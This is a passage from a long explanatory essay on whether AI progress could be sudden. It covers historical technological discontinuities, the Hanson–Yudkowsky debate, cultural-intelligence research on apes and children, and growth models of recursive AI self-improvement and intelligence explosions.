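| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
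| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | about 500 |
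| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses likely causes of jumps in technological progress. Some jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives.

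A technology can make a huge jump on one measure without being very useful. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. However, their size had been growing more like a hyperbola, and the ship was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Choosing between the two readings of economic history raises the same problem, since the industrial revolution is a much bigger jump if people expected the farming era's growth rate to continue than if they expected it to rise.

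These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) collected about 90 suggestions, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora. It found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) and treats this as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies instead and found 12 that seemed to have made a big jump. The author guessed that about four, or 8 per cent of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought that even this might be too high.

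Sometimes progress stayed faster after a jump. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before its jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. For other well-known advances, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years on the measures it checked. These advances included penicillin (measured by deaths from syphilis), chess programs (measured by their ratings between 1984 and 2018), and AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and made neural networks popular.

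## The rise of humans as an argument about sudden AI progress

Some researchers think the best precedent for a sudden takeoff in AI is the rise of humans, which began long before farming or industry. A takeoff is a period in which AI capability, or its effect on the world, rises much faster than before. Animals had already had brains for more than 500 million years when the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived, about six million years ago. Since then, human brains have grown to three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have spread across the world, transformed much of its land and reached the Moon.

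The argument has four steps:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains in size and basic design, and the differences evolved quickly.
2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
3. The changes in the brain caused this difference in power, so a modest change to a mind can greatly increase what it can do.
4. AI developers could make a comparable change to an AI system, and much faster than evolution did.

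Step 4 looks easy to defend if size is what matters, since the number of transistors on a chip grew fourfold in three years when it was doubling every 18 months. Step 3 is harder to defend. Human brains had reached their present size long before 10,000 BC, yet by Kremer's estimates only about 4 million people were alive then. Most of the difference in power developed after that, without any comparable change in the brain.

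### Cascades, cycles and insight

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known version of the argument. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers discuss early humans. One has watched evolution take millions of years to produce complex machinery, and finds it absurd that brains could do so within centuries. The other expects this to happen but can only guess why chimpanzees won't keep up. One guess is that learning in childhood compounds like interest, and another is that being slightly better at abstract thought makes the search for ideas much faster. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy proves nothing by itself, and meant it as a warning against rejecting a forecast because it sounds ridiculous.

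*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three ways steady effort can lead to sudden progress. One is a cascade, in which one improvement makes a different one possible. Yudkowsky guesses that among human ancestors, the ability to model other individuals led to better self-knowledge, then to language, then to politics and a growing advantage for those who could outwit their rivals. Farming later led to regular trade, debt records and writing. Evolution may have worked at the same rate as before but reached a series of large improvements, each easy to find from the last. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know the actual order, which the fossil record hardly shows.

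In a cycle, the same feedback repeats. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of further atoms split by the neutrons from one splitting atom. At a k of 0.9994, a chain that starts with one split contains about 1,700 splits on average before it dies out. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. The earlier example of inventions that combine in pairs has the same threshold of 1, since progress sustains itself once each new invention leads to at least one more.

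Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. AI researchers with an insight into intelligence could gain a large lead over those without it. Yudkowsky also expects an AI system's progress to change abruptly once it can do AI research itself.

The reactor shows that a small change can have a large effect near a threshold, but it is little help in locating the threshold for AI. Fermi could calculate k because each fission was much like the last. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and that there is no common unit for counting discoveries. The argument therefore makes a sudden takeoff conceivable, but doesn't show how likely it is or when it would happen.

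### What the growth of the brain suggests

Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), draws more specific conclusions from human evolution. Brains grew about fourfold in roughly five million years. Human intelligence therefore didn't require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against models in which each small gain in intelligence requires many times more computing power.

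He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains process information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a modern human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

Yudkowsky next argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with slightly less tissue. If further thinking were of little use, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Human ancestors' brains became larger instead. He concludes that better ways of thinking increased the value of additional brain tissue, and that returns to intelligence did not fall sharply along the way.

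This is good evidence that larger brains helped human ancestors survive or reproduce. It is weaker evidence that larger brains made them much better at solving problems in general, because evolution selects for surviving children. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction, noting that the mathematician John von Neumann, famous for his intelligence, had only one child. A larger brain could also have been useful mainly because there was more to learn from other people.

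### Hanson's reply: culture made the difference

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the arguments that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI system. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farming or industrial societies did, and Hanson argued that they would not.

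Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, agrees that humans gained an enormous advantage over chimpanzees, but attributes it mainly to culture. Chimpanzees also pass on some skills, but language made human culture more precise and easier to spread, and humans had more use for culture because their hands were free and they travelled more widely. Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of the abilities that support it. His account therefore also has a threshold, but crossing it doesn't require a powerful new brain design.

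He also offers other explanations for most of the evidence that Yudkowsky used to argue that such designs remain undiscovered.

| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Choice of partners, skills that support each other, or general brain chemistry could cause this |
| People make many systematic errors in reasoning | Every mind has to trade some accuracy for speed and lower cost |
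| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | They can't do simpler jobs either, even those they seem clever enough for, because most animals refuse to take orders |
| Science, once invented, sped up progress in many fields | It needed enough people in contact with one another and no change in the brain |

Yudkowsky replies that no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human researcher, so the quality of minds must matter more than their number. This is a strong argument against anyone who attributes human success to population alone. It is less of a problem for Hanson, because a human who had grown up without language or teaching couldn't do the researcher's work either.

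Hanson adds that the first humans didn't immediately support a larger population than their ancestors had. Only the growth rate rose, as it did later with farming and industry. He estimates that the hunting economy took 224,000 years to double. Humans therefore changed the world extremely slowly at first, even if the underlying change in the brain was fast by evolutionary standards.

### Who could copy the leader

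Chimpanzees couldn't acquire human genes or learn human language well enough to benefit from human inventions, whereas people outside the first farming and industrial societies could adopt new crops and machines. Hanson says those societies gained smaller leads than humans did over chimpanzees mainly because information spread more easily. If AI developers can also copy one another, human dominance over chimpanzees is a misleading precedent for the lead one AI project could gain.

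Yudkowsky responded that a person can't adopt a better algorithm for the brain, so humans might fall behind AI systems just as chimpanzees fell behind humans. This doesn't show that one AI system would leave the others behind. Hanson asked why one system's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the rest. His conclusion depends on there being no effective barrier to that spread, such as secrecy or designs too different for one system to use another's improvements.

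Hanson also compared self-improving AI with a company whose tools help to improve one another. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to trying this. He proposed such a set of tools in 1962, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

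Yudkowsky thinks that Engelbart's feedback was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5 per cent of a team's performance, making the tool 50 per cent better improves the team by only 2.5 per cent. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25 per cent and is more likely to find a further improvement. Copying and pasting saved Engelbart's team some typing, but most of the work was thinking, which the tools didn't change. An AI system that improved its own thinking would get stronger feedback. How much stronger depends on how much of its progress comes from its own thinking and how much from outside hardware, experiments and discoveries.

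The two also disagreed about how to test these ideas. Hanson preferred concepts from economics that researchers had already tried in many settings, and he saw little support in the historical record for Yudkowsky's view that the change from apes to humans was much larger than later changes. Yudkowsky objected that economic models assume unchanged human minds, an assumption that would no longer hold with AI.

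He also argued that better designs need not increase population or output. A new kind of wolf might be 20 per cent better at hunting but need 10 per cent more energy. It would replace the old kind, yet the total number of wolves could fall. The example is sound, but the argument makes his theory harder to test, because slow growth is no longer evidence against it.

### Whether the gain can happen again

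If humans gained mostly by crossing a single threshold, such as the ability to accumulate knowledge, the gain may not be repeatable. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and accepts that larger populations, language and better brains all contributed, so giving more credit to one leaves less for the others. The Moon landing therefore doesn't by itself show how much better a single human brain is than a chimpanzee's.

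He replies that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People can describe what they know, but they can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein. AI systems might be able to do both. He acknowledges the possible objection that going from no shared knowledge to a little may bring a far larger gain than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. But he notes that the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing.

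Some people who accept the cultural explanation of humans' rise doubt that it implies sudden AI progress. Other animals had accumulated almost no culture, so the culture early humans built had no serious rival. An AI system that accumulates knowledge slightly faster than people do would start alongside an advanced human economy. At first it might resemble an excellent professor or an easily copied worker, and speed up that economy from within. This reasoning assumes that the first such systems are only slightly better than people. It wouldn't apply to a system that could make most of the discoveries it needed from existing knowledge and equipment.

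Yudkowsky finds it implausible that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. That is a fair objection to the claim that no important thresholds remain, but it doesn't show that AI systems will soon reach one, or that the next one will bring gains as large as those from culture.

### Comparing children with other apes

The cultural intelligence hypothesis is the view that humans surpass other apes mainly because they learn better from one another. In its best-known test, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or started school.

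*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, which used the same procedures, describes 16 tasks in two groups. Physical tasks test how well an individual understands space, quantity and cause. In one, the participant has to judge which of two amounts is larger. Social tasks test learning from others, communication and understanding others' goals and perceptions. In one, the participant can learn how to shake a reward out of a tube by watching someone else do it.

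The children and the chimpanzees got about 68 per cent of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks the children scored about 74 per cent, roughly twice what either ape species scored. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and her colleagues therefore concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these appear early in life.

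The equal physical scores are not very surprising, because the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would certainly do much better than a toddler. The experiment shows that children's social skills are far ahead of chimpanzees' at an age when their physical skills are similar, but it doesn't show how well human adults would reason about the physical world without culture.

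Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would show this. Some people cite the very limited abilities of children who grew up with almost no human contact. But such children usually also suffered severe neglect, which can harm development in ways unrelated to missing knowledge.

The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because their testers belonged to another species. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, review evidence that chimpanzees choose the right object more often when the experimenter competes with them for food than when the experimenter tries to help. Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on the physical tasks, and orangutans more used to people solved problems better.

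Other evidence suggests the scores are fairly reliable. When researchers retested some chimpanzees two years later, overall performance was similar. Chimpanzees raised by their mothers and those raised by people scored about the same on 13 of the 16 tasks. Schubiger and colleagues conclude that factors such as motivation cause little error if researchers control for them properly, but that several primate tests still need checking and perhaps redesigning.

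A harder problem is that the tasks may not distinguish well between very different minds. Baboons and macaques have much smaller brains than chimpanzees but got largely similar results on the same tasks. Ravens also performed much like great apes on a version adapted for birds. Similar scores for children and chimpanzees are therefore weak evidence that the two reason equally well about the physical world. The large gap in social scores is harder to explain this way, although it may be partly because people designed the tasks with human skills in mind.

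### Social learning may also improve individual learning

Another version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis makes it harder to separate culture from individual brains. It predicts that species with more opportunities to learn from others will also evolve to be better at learning alone, because both kinds of learning use some of the same abilities. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this by comparing Sumatran and Bornean orangutans, two closely related species, living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are the more sociable species in the wild.

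The Sumatran orangutans solved problems better. They were also more cautious when exploring and better at holding back a first impulse. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but two species provide only one comparison, and they may differ in other ways that affect problem-solving. If the prediction is right, a long history of social learning could have made individual humans cleverer, so evidence that culture mattered would not be evidence against individual intelligence mattering too.

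MacLean (2016) draws a related distinction between the question of how culture affects what humans can do together and the question of how humans became so dependent on culture. Hanson's account mostly addresses the first question. A supporter of Yudkowsky can accept that culture explains the Moon landing and still argue that a modest change in the brain made such a culture possible.

### Brains and culture enlarging each other

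Michael Muthukrishna, Michael Doebeli, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich simulated how this could happen in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. Each individual is born, learns alone or from others, may move to another group, and then survives or dies. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, which helps the individual survive, but it also needs more energy. A group with more useful knowledge can support more members.

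These assumptions imply a feedback loop. When a group knows more, its young have more to learn, so larger brains and better social learning become more valuable. Individuals with these traits preserve more knowledge, and the group can grow, which gives the young more people to learn from. A longer childhood also becomes worthwhile because it gives them more time to learn.

In most simulated species the loop stops early, because the drawbacks of a slightly larger brain outweigh the benefits of the extra knowledge. It continues until cumulative culture emerges only under narrow conditions. Copying must be very accurate, as explained earlier. Individuals must already be fairly good at learning alone, or there will be little worth copying. Knowledge must be useful enough in the species' environment to outweigh the drawbacks of a larger brain. It also helps if a few successful individuals don't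 produce most of the next generation.

This model could explain why only one living lineage of apes developed such a rich culture, even though its starting point was similar to the others'. The relationships it predicts between brain size, group size and social learning also appear in data on living animals, though often weakly. The simulations show that the process is possible, but not that human ancestors met all the conditions, because nobody knows how accurately those ancestors copied one another millions of years ago.

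If the model is broadly right, it changes step 3 of the original argument. Human brains would have become large partly because there was already culture to store in them, so brain growth would be both a cause and a result of the rise in capability. Comparing a small change in the brain with a huge change in power leaves out the effect of growing capability on the brain.

### Opposite forecasts from the same hypothesis

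Some people think the cultural explanation makes a threshold in AI more plausible. In Muthukrishna's model, natural selection rewards individuals who acquire more useful knowledge, and a rapid rise can still follow once the conditions are right. This offers a reply to the common objection that evolution wasn't aiming at intelligence, so its uneven progress reveals little about deliberate research. On this view, AI systems must first become good enough at learning for themselves. If they then start to learn well from one another, their abilities could grow much faster.

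This forecast assumes that AI abilities will develop in roughly the same order as human abilities did, and even the human order is uncertain. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has suggested that people acquire their special skills for social learning through culture, by building on temperament, attention and working memory. If so, developers might not need to add a separate ability to learn from others, and any threshold might lie in those more general traits.

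Others use the cultural explanation to argue that the rise of humans is weak evidence for sudden AI progress. Early human ancestors had little culture to learn from, so they gained little by learning from others more effectively. And because they learned poorly from each other, little culture accumulated. Once social learning and culture both began to improve, each accelerated the other. AI language models, by contrast, are trained on much of what people have written, and their developers have had a reason from the beginning to make them better at using it. Human knowledge also changes little while a model is being trained, so the model's ability to learn and the culture it learns from don't both rise rapidly from almost nothing.

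The weakness of this argument is that access to knowledge isn't enough without the ability to use it. A chimpanzee in a library can't learn from the books. The argument assumes that models' ability to use what people have written will keep improving gradually, as it generally has so far, and that no important part of it will appear suddenly. The argument also applies only until AI systems produce much of the new knowledge themselves. After that, better systems could add to the knowledge that later systems learn from.

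The two forecasts are about different stages. AI systems might progress fairly smoothly while learning what humans already know, and still reach a threshold when they start to build mainly on one another's discoveries. The history of human culture makes that second stage conceivable, but it is not a close precedent for the transition from the first stage to the second, because humans never had another species' complete written knowledge to start from.

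### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano accepts that human capability rose abruptly, but he doesn't expect AI progress to follow the same pattern. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees and their ancestors for reproductive success, which for most of that time depended on skills other than making technology or accumulating culture. A fairly simple change could therefore have greatly improved their cultural abilities and still not have evolved earlier. AI developers try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so they should find such changes sooner and in smaller steps.

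Christiano gives two reasons for thinking that evolution wasn't selecting for culture, even though culture eventually helped humans to reproduce. Natural selection can't favor skills for benefits they will bring many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, and someone who passes on knowledge may gain very little even if the whole group benefits greatly.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave 50 per cent to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent to the claim that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15 per cent.

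A reader asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that the questions were several steps removed from the original one, and that each step made him less sure he was arguing about the right thing. The 15 per cent is therefore his estimate for one line of reasoning, and the remaining 85 per cent isn't the probability of a sudden takeoff.

Ngo also considered why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave rough probabilities for the main reason.

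| Main reason | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until a species has other skills | 40% | Capability could rise quickly once those skills are in place |
| Culture would have been useful, but evolution selected for it only weakly | 45% | Supports Christiano, since developers can select for it directly |
| Cultural skills are complex and need other abilities first | 15% | Developers could add important skills quickly once the earlier abilities exist |

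The first reason in the table fits Lewis and Laland's work on transmission fidelity, since small gains in accuracy could make culture useful quite abruptly. But skills differ in difficulty, so a species might become able to pass on fishing long before house-building. Its total stock of skills could then grow gradually even if each skill had a sharp threshold.

Ngo is unsure about weak selection because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles. For instance, language is useless to a lone speaker, but it could have started among relatives, as other forms of helping may have. But he finds it fairly plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

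### Shah's reply and the role of oversight

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought Ngo had misidentified the main disagreement. Shah argued that some fairly simple changes must have made human ancestors better at culture, or humans wouldn't have evolved. He thought the important question was whether AI developers are selecting for the relevant abilities. He compared evolution to a physics student who learns a lot of mathematics along the way and later takes up abstract algebra. The student's ability in algebra rises suddenly, although progress in physics was steady. Someone who had studied algebra from the start would have improved more evenly.

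Shah also questioned whether a little culture would have helped an individual animal to have more offspring. If not, evolution would not have favoured it, even if it was useful for building a civilisation. He expects that if people bred monkeys for signs of culture and intelligence, an experiment that would take far too long to run, the path to a civilisation would be much smoother than the human one. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similarly uneven path.

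Ngo also objects that developers who want useful systems can still overlook an important idea for years. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* set out limits of simple neural networks, many AI researchers dismissed neural networks altogether, though they later became the basis of modern AI. Christiano can reply that AI Impacts found that technologies seldom jump far ahead of their trends, which suggests that even important discoveries usually bring gradual gains.

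AI may differ from most other technologies because computing power has been growing so quickly. Suppose an old method gains one point on a test for every tenfold increase in computing power, and a new method gains two. Switching to the new method raises the score from 2 to 4 if researchers discover it after a hundredfold increase, but from 6 to 12 if they discover it after a millionfold increase. A later discovery causes a larger jump only if new ideas and computing power make each other more effective. If computing power can instead replace good ideas, its steady growth should make progress smoother. Ngo thought AI had probably moved towards the case in which ideas and computing power reinforce each other, but he was very uncertain.

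Developers may also fail to select for exactly what they want. They train neural networks by automatically adjusting large numbers of internal values, and they poorly understand the results. If they reward performance on easily measured tasks and hope for broader abilities, a useful ability could appear as a side effect, much as culture did in evolution. Shah would find this more convincing with evidence that developers are failing to select for intelligence or cultural learning. Christiano's argument requires developers' measures to reward small improvements in the abilities that eventually matter most, though the measures needn't be perfect.

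They disagree less than the labels "gradual" and "sudden" suggest. Ngo notes that even Christiano's continuous takeoff would be much faster than most people outside this debate expect. Ngo thinks it would be more useful to compare both views with Hanson's, in which AI moves the economy onto a steeper exponential path.

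## What changes when AI systems do the innovating

In the models of cultural evolution, people copy skills imperfectly, populations grow through births, and someone has to test each new combination. AI changes all three, but by very different amounts.

### Copies without errors

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that developers can copy with practically 100 per cent transmission fidelity, so its skills last as long as someone keeps the file. New copies also avoid the increasing time and effort that learning requires, because each starts with all the skills of the original. Developers face those demands again only when they train a new model from scratch.

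Exact copying prevents skill from being lost, but it does not by itself accelerate progress. It also removes the source of improvement in Henrich's model, where a few pupils surpass their teacher through lucky errors and experiments. Without variation in copying, average skill stays the same however many copies there are, so improvement has to come from deliberate research.

Identical copies of an AI model also share blind spots. In the experiments on group size, partly separate groups could do better than fully connected ones because they explored different solutions. A million copies of one model might explore fewer alternatives than a million different people, though developers can vary the copies' instructions.

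### Innovators that run on chips

In Kremer's model, better farming supports more people, but a baby needs about 20 years to become an inventor. A company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a free computer. Ord writes the amount of AI research labour as L = CA, where C is the computing power used for research and A is how efficiently AI systems use it. If researchers halve the computing power each AI worker needs, the same chips can run twice as many workers.

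Putting this into Jones's equation for ideas that get harder to find gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic when λ, the benefit of extra researchers, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.75, each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent less time than the last when β is 0.5, but 19 per cent more when β is 1. AI could therefore restore the feedback loop that ended when richer families stopped having more children, but only if software ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

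Ord calls this a "labour explosion", because the number of AI workers grows while each stays equally capable. Developers could also make each worker more capable, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound. The model assumes that AI systems do all the research.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how fast the AI workforce could grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would support 25 times as many AI workers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 AI researchers would grow to outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in 17 months. The estimate depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the recent pace.

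### Testing ideas in software and in the physical world

AI systems can propose combinations far faster than people can, so testing matters even more than it did in Weitzman's model. A computer can often check within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster. A drug still has to go through trials in people, and AI cannot shorten the time a patient's disease takes to progress.

Testing ideas in software also requires computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of AI researchers grows faster than the supply of chips for their experiments, most of their ideas will have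 to wait to be tested. Attempts to measure how far extra labour can make up for fewer experiments have been inconclusive.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared people and AI systems on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, and most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions to an already highly optimised version. METR estimated that people would have achieved about a 4 per cent improvement for $10,000, but called this estimate very uncertain.

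Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents may quickly take the low-hanging fruit and then contribute little more. Progress would then come in bursts, much as in Kolodny and colleagues' model, where people make a lucky leap, soon find the tools that go with it, and then wait for the next leap.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation. They expect smaller gains in high-energy physics and drug development. Robots could eventually build more laboratories and factories, but high-tech factories now take one to three years to build. In one of their examples, automated factories use 75 per cent of their capacity to build new ones, which takes two years, and the number of factories doubles about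 every 2.5 years.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. The usual growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, rules this out only because the feedback is written as a power of A. It gives exponential growth when r is 1 and a finite-time singularity when r is even slightly higher.

He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises beyond every limit as A increases. To find out whether A ever becomes infinite, he adds up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is:

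t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite. Computing it is the continuous version of adding up the waits between inventions, as Steel and colleagues did. If f(A) is A², the total time is 1/A₀, so A reaches infinity in finite time. If f(A) is A, the integral grows with log A without limit, so there is no singularity.

Between these cases lies:

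dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. But A never becomes infinite at a finite date, because the integral grows with log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no limit. The solution is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every decade, A reaches 100 after one decade, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four.

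Such an equation could describe A researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil proposed the same form in his discussion with Vinge and Moravec, partly because it avoids infinity. The range of such equations is narrow, however. Replacing log A with its square is enough to produce a singularity, and a small tendency for ideas to get harder to find could make growth slower than exponential.

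This makes a singularity hard to predict from measurements. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, its growth would be super-exponential. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would never become infinite. Whether the integral is finite depends on how f(A) behaves at all higher levels of A, which nobody has yet observed.

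Some measures can also reach infinity without anything infinite happening. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between mistakes on that kind of task becomes infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, has a similar problem. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

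### Why a singularity needs ever shorter loops

In models that use differential equations, every tiny gain immediately starts to produce further gains. In practice, a new AI system can contribute only after its predecessor has helped design it and developers have built it. Ord calls the time for one full turn of this feedback loop the generation time.

If capability starts at 1 and each year-long loop adds the square of the current level, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five years. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same start, reaches infinity after one year. When every loop takes the same amount of time, capability cannot reach such a singularity, however large the gains become, because only a finite number of loops fit into any period.

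The table shows how long a series of loops takes if the first one lasts two years.

| Length of later loops | Time for 10 loops | 100 loops | 1,000 loops | Can there be a singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years | No |
| 2 years divided by the number of the loop | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | 15.0 years | No |
| Half as long each time | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | Yes |
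| Half as long each time, but never below a month | 4.3 years | 11.8 years | 86.8 years | No |

The third row is an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers take over the work of improving computers. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers' speed and halves the time to the next doubling, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all the loops to add up to a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability to eventually pass every finite level. The gain can shrink from one loop to the next. If the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, infinitely many loops fit into about 100 years and capability still becomes infinite. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies capability enormously.

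Developers are very unlikely to be able to shorten the whole loop towards zero, so Ord considers super-exponential growth without a singularity the more likely form of an explosion. In one plausible sequence he describes, AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth speeds up as AI systems shorten the loop, then settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. The absence of a singularity doesn't make this growth manageable. In the last row of the table, capability would grow about 4,000-fold a year once loops took a month, assuming each loop doubled it.

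### Human generations, research projects and training runs

The same improvement has very different effects in loops of different lengths. This table assumes that every loop improves a technology by 10 per cent.

| Loop | Assumed length | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human generation teaches the next | 25 years | 0.4% | 182 years |
| A research project leads to the next | 1 year | 10% | 7.3 years |
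| A new AI model helps to train its successor | 3 months | 46% | 1.8 years |

Human culture doesn't always need a new generation to change, because adults copy useful ideas from one another within days. But the loop between population and technology does take a generation, since a larger food supply adds inventors only after children grow up. A research project depends on thinking, experiments and the work of colleagues, and AI may speed up only some of these. The time a training run takes also depends on the number of chips and how long it takes to evaluate the result.

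Ord describes loops that could improve AI over different timescales. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips, could take decades, while developing a better way to train a model could take months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, within seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, so the agent would probably soon run out of ways to improve it.

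The slowest remaining step limits the whole loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which develops Claude. If writing code took 60 per cent of a project's time and AI reduced that to zero, the project would still take 40 per cent as long as before. Developers could remove human review, but they would lose one of their checks on the AI's code.

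### A growing society instead of a single mind

An AI takeoff need not involve a single machine that redesigns itself. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have reconstructed alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy later let institutions coordinate work for longer than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

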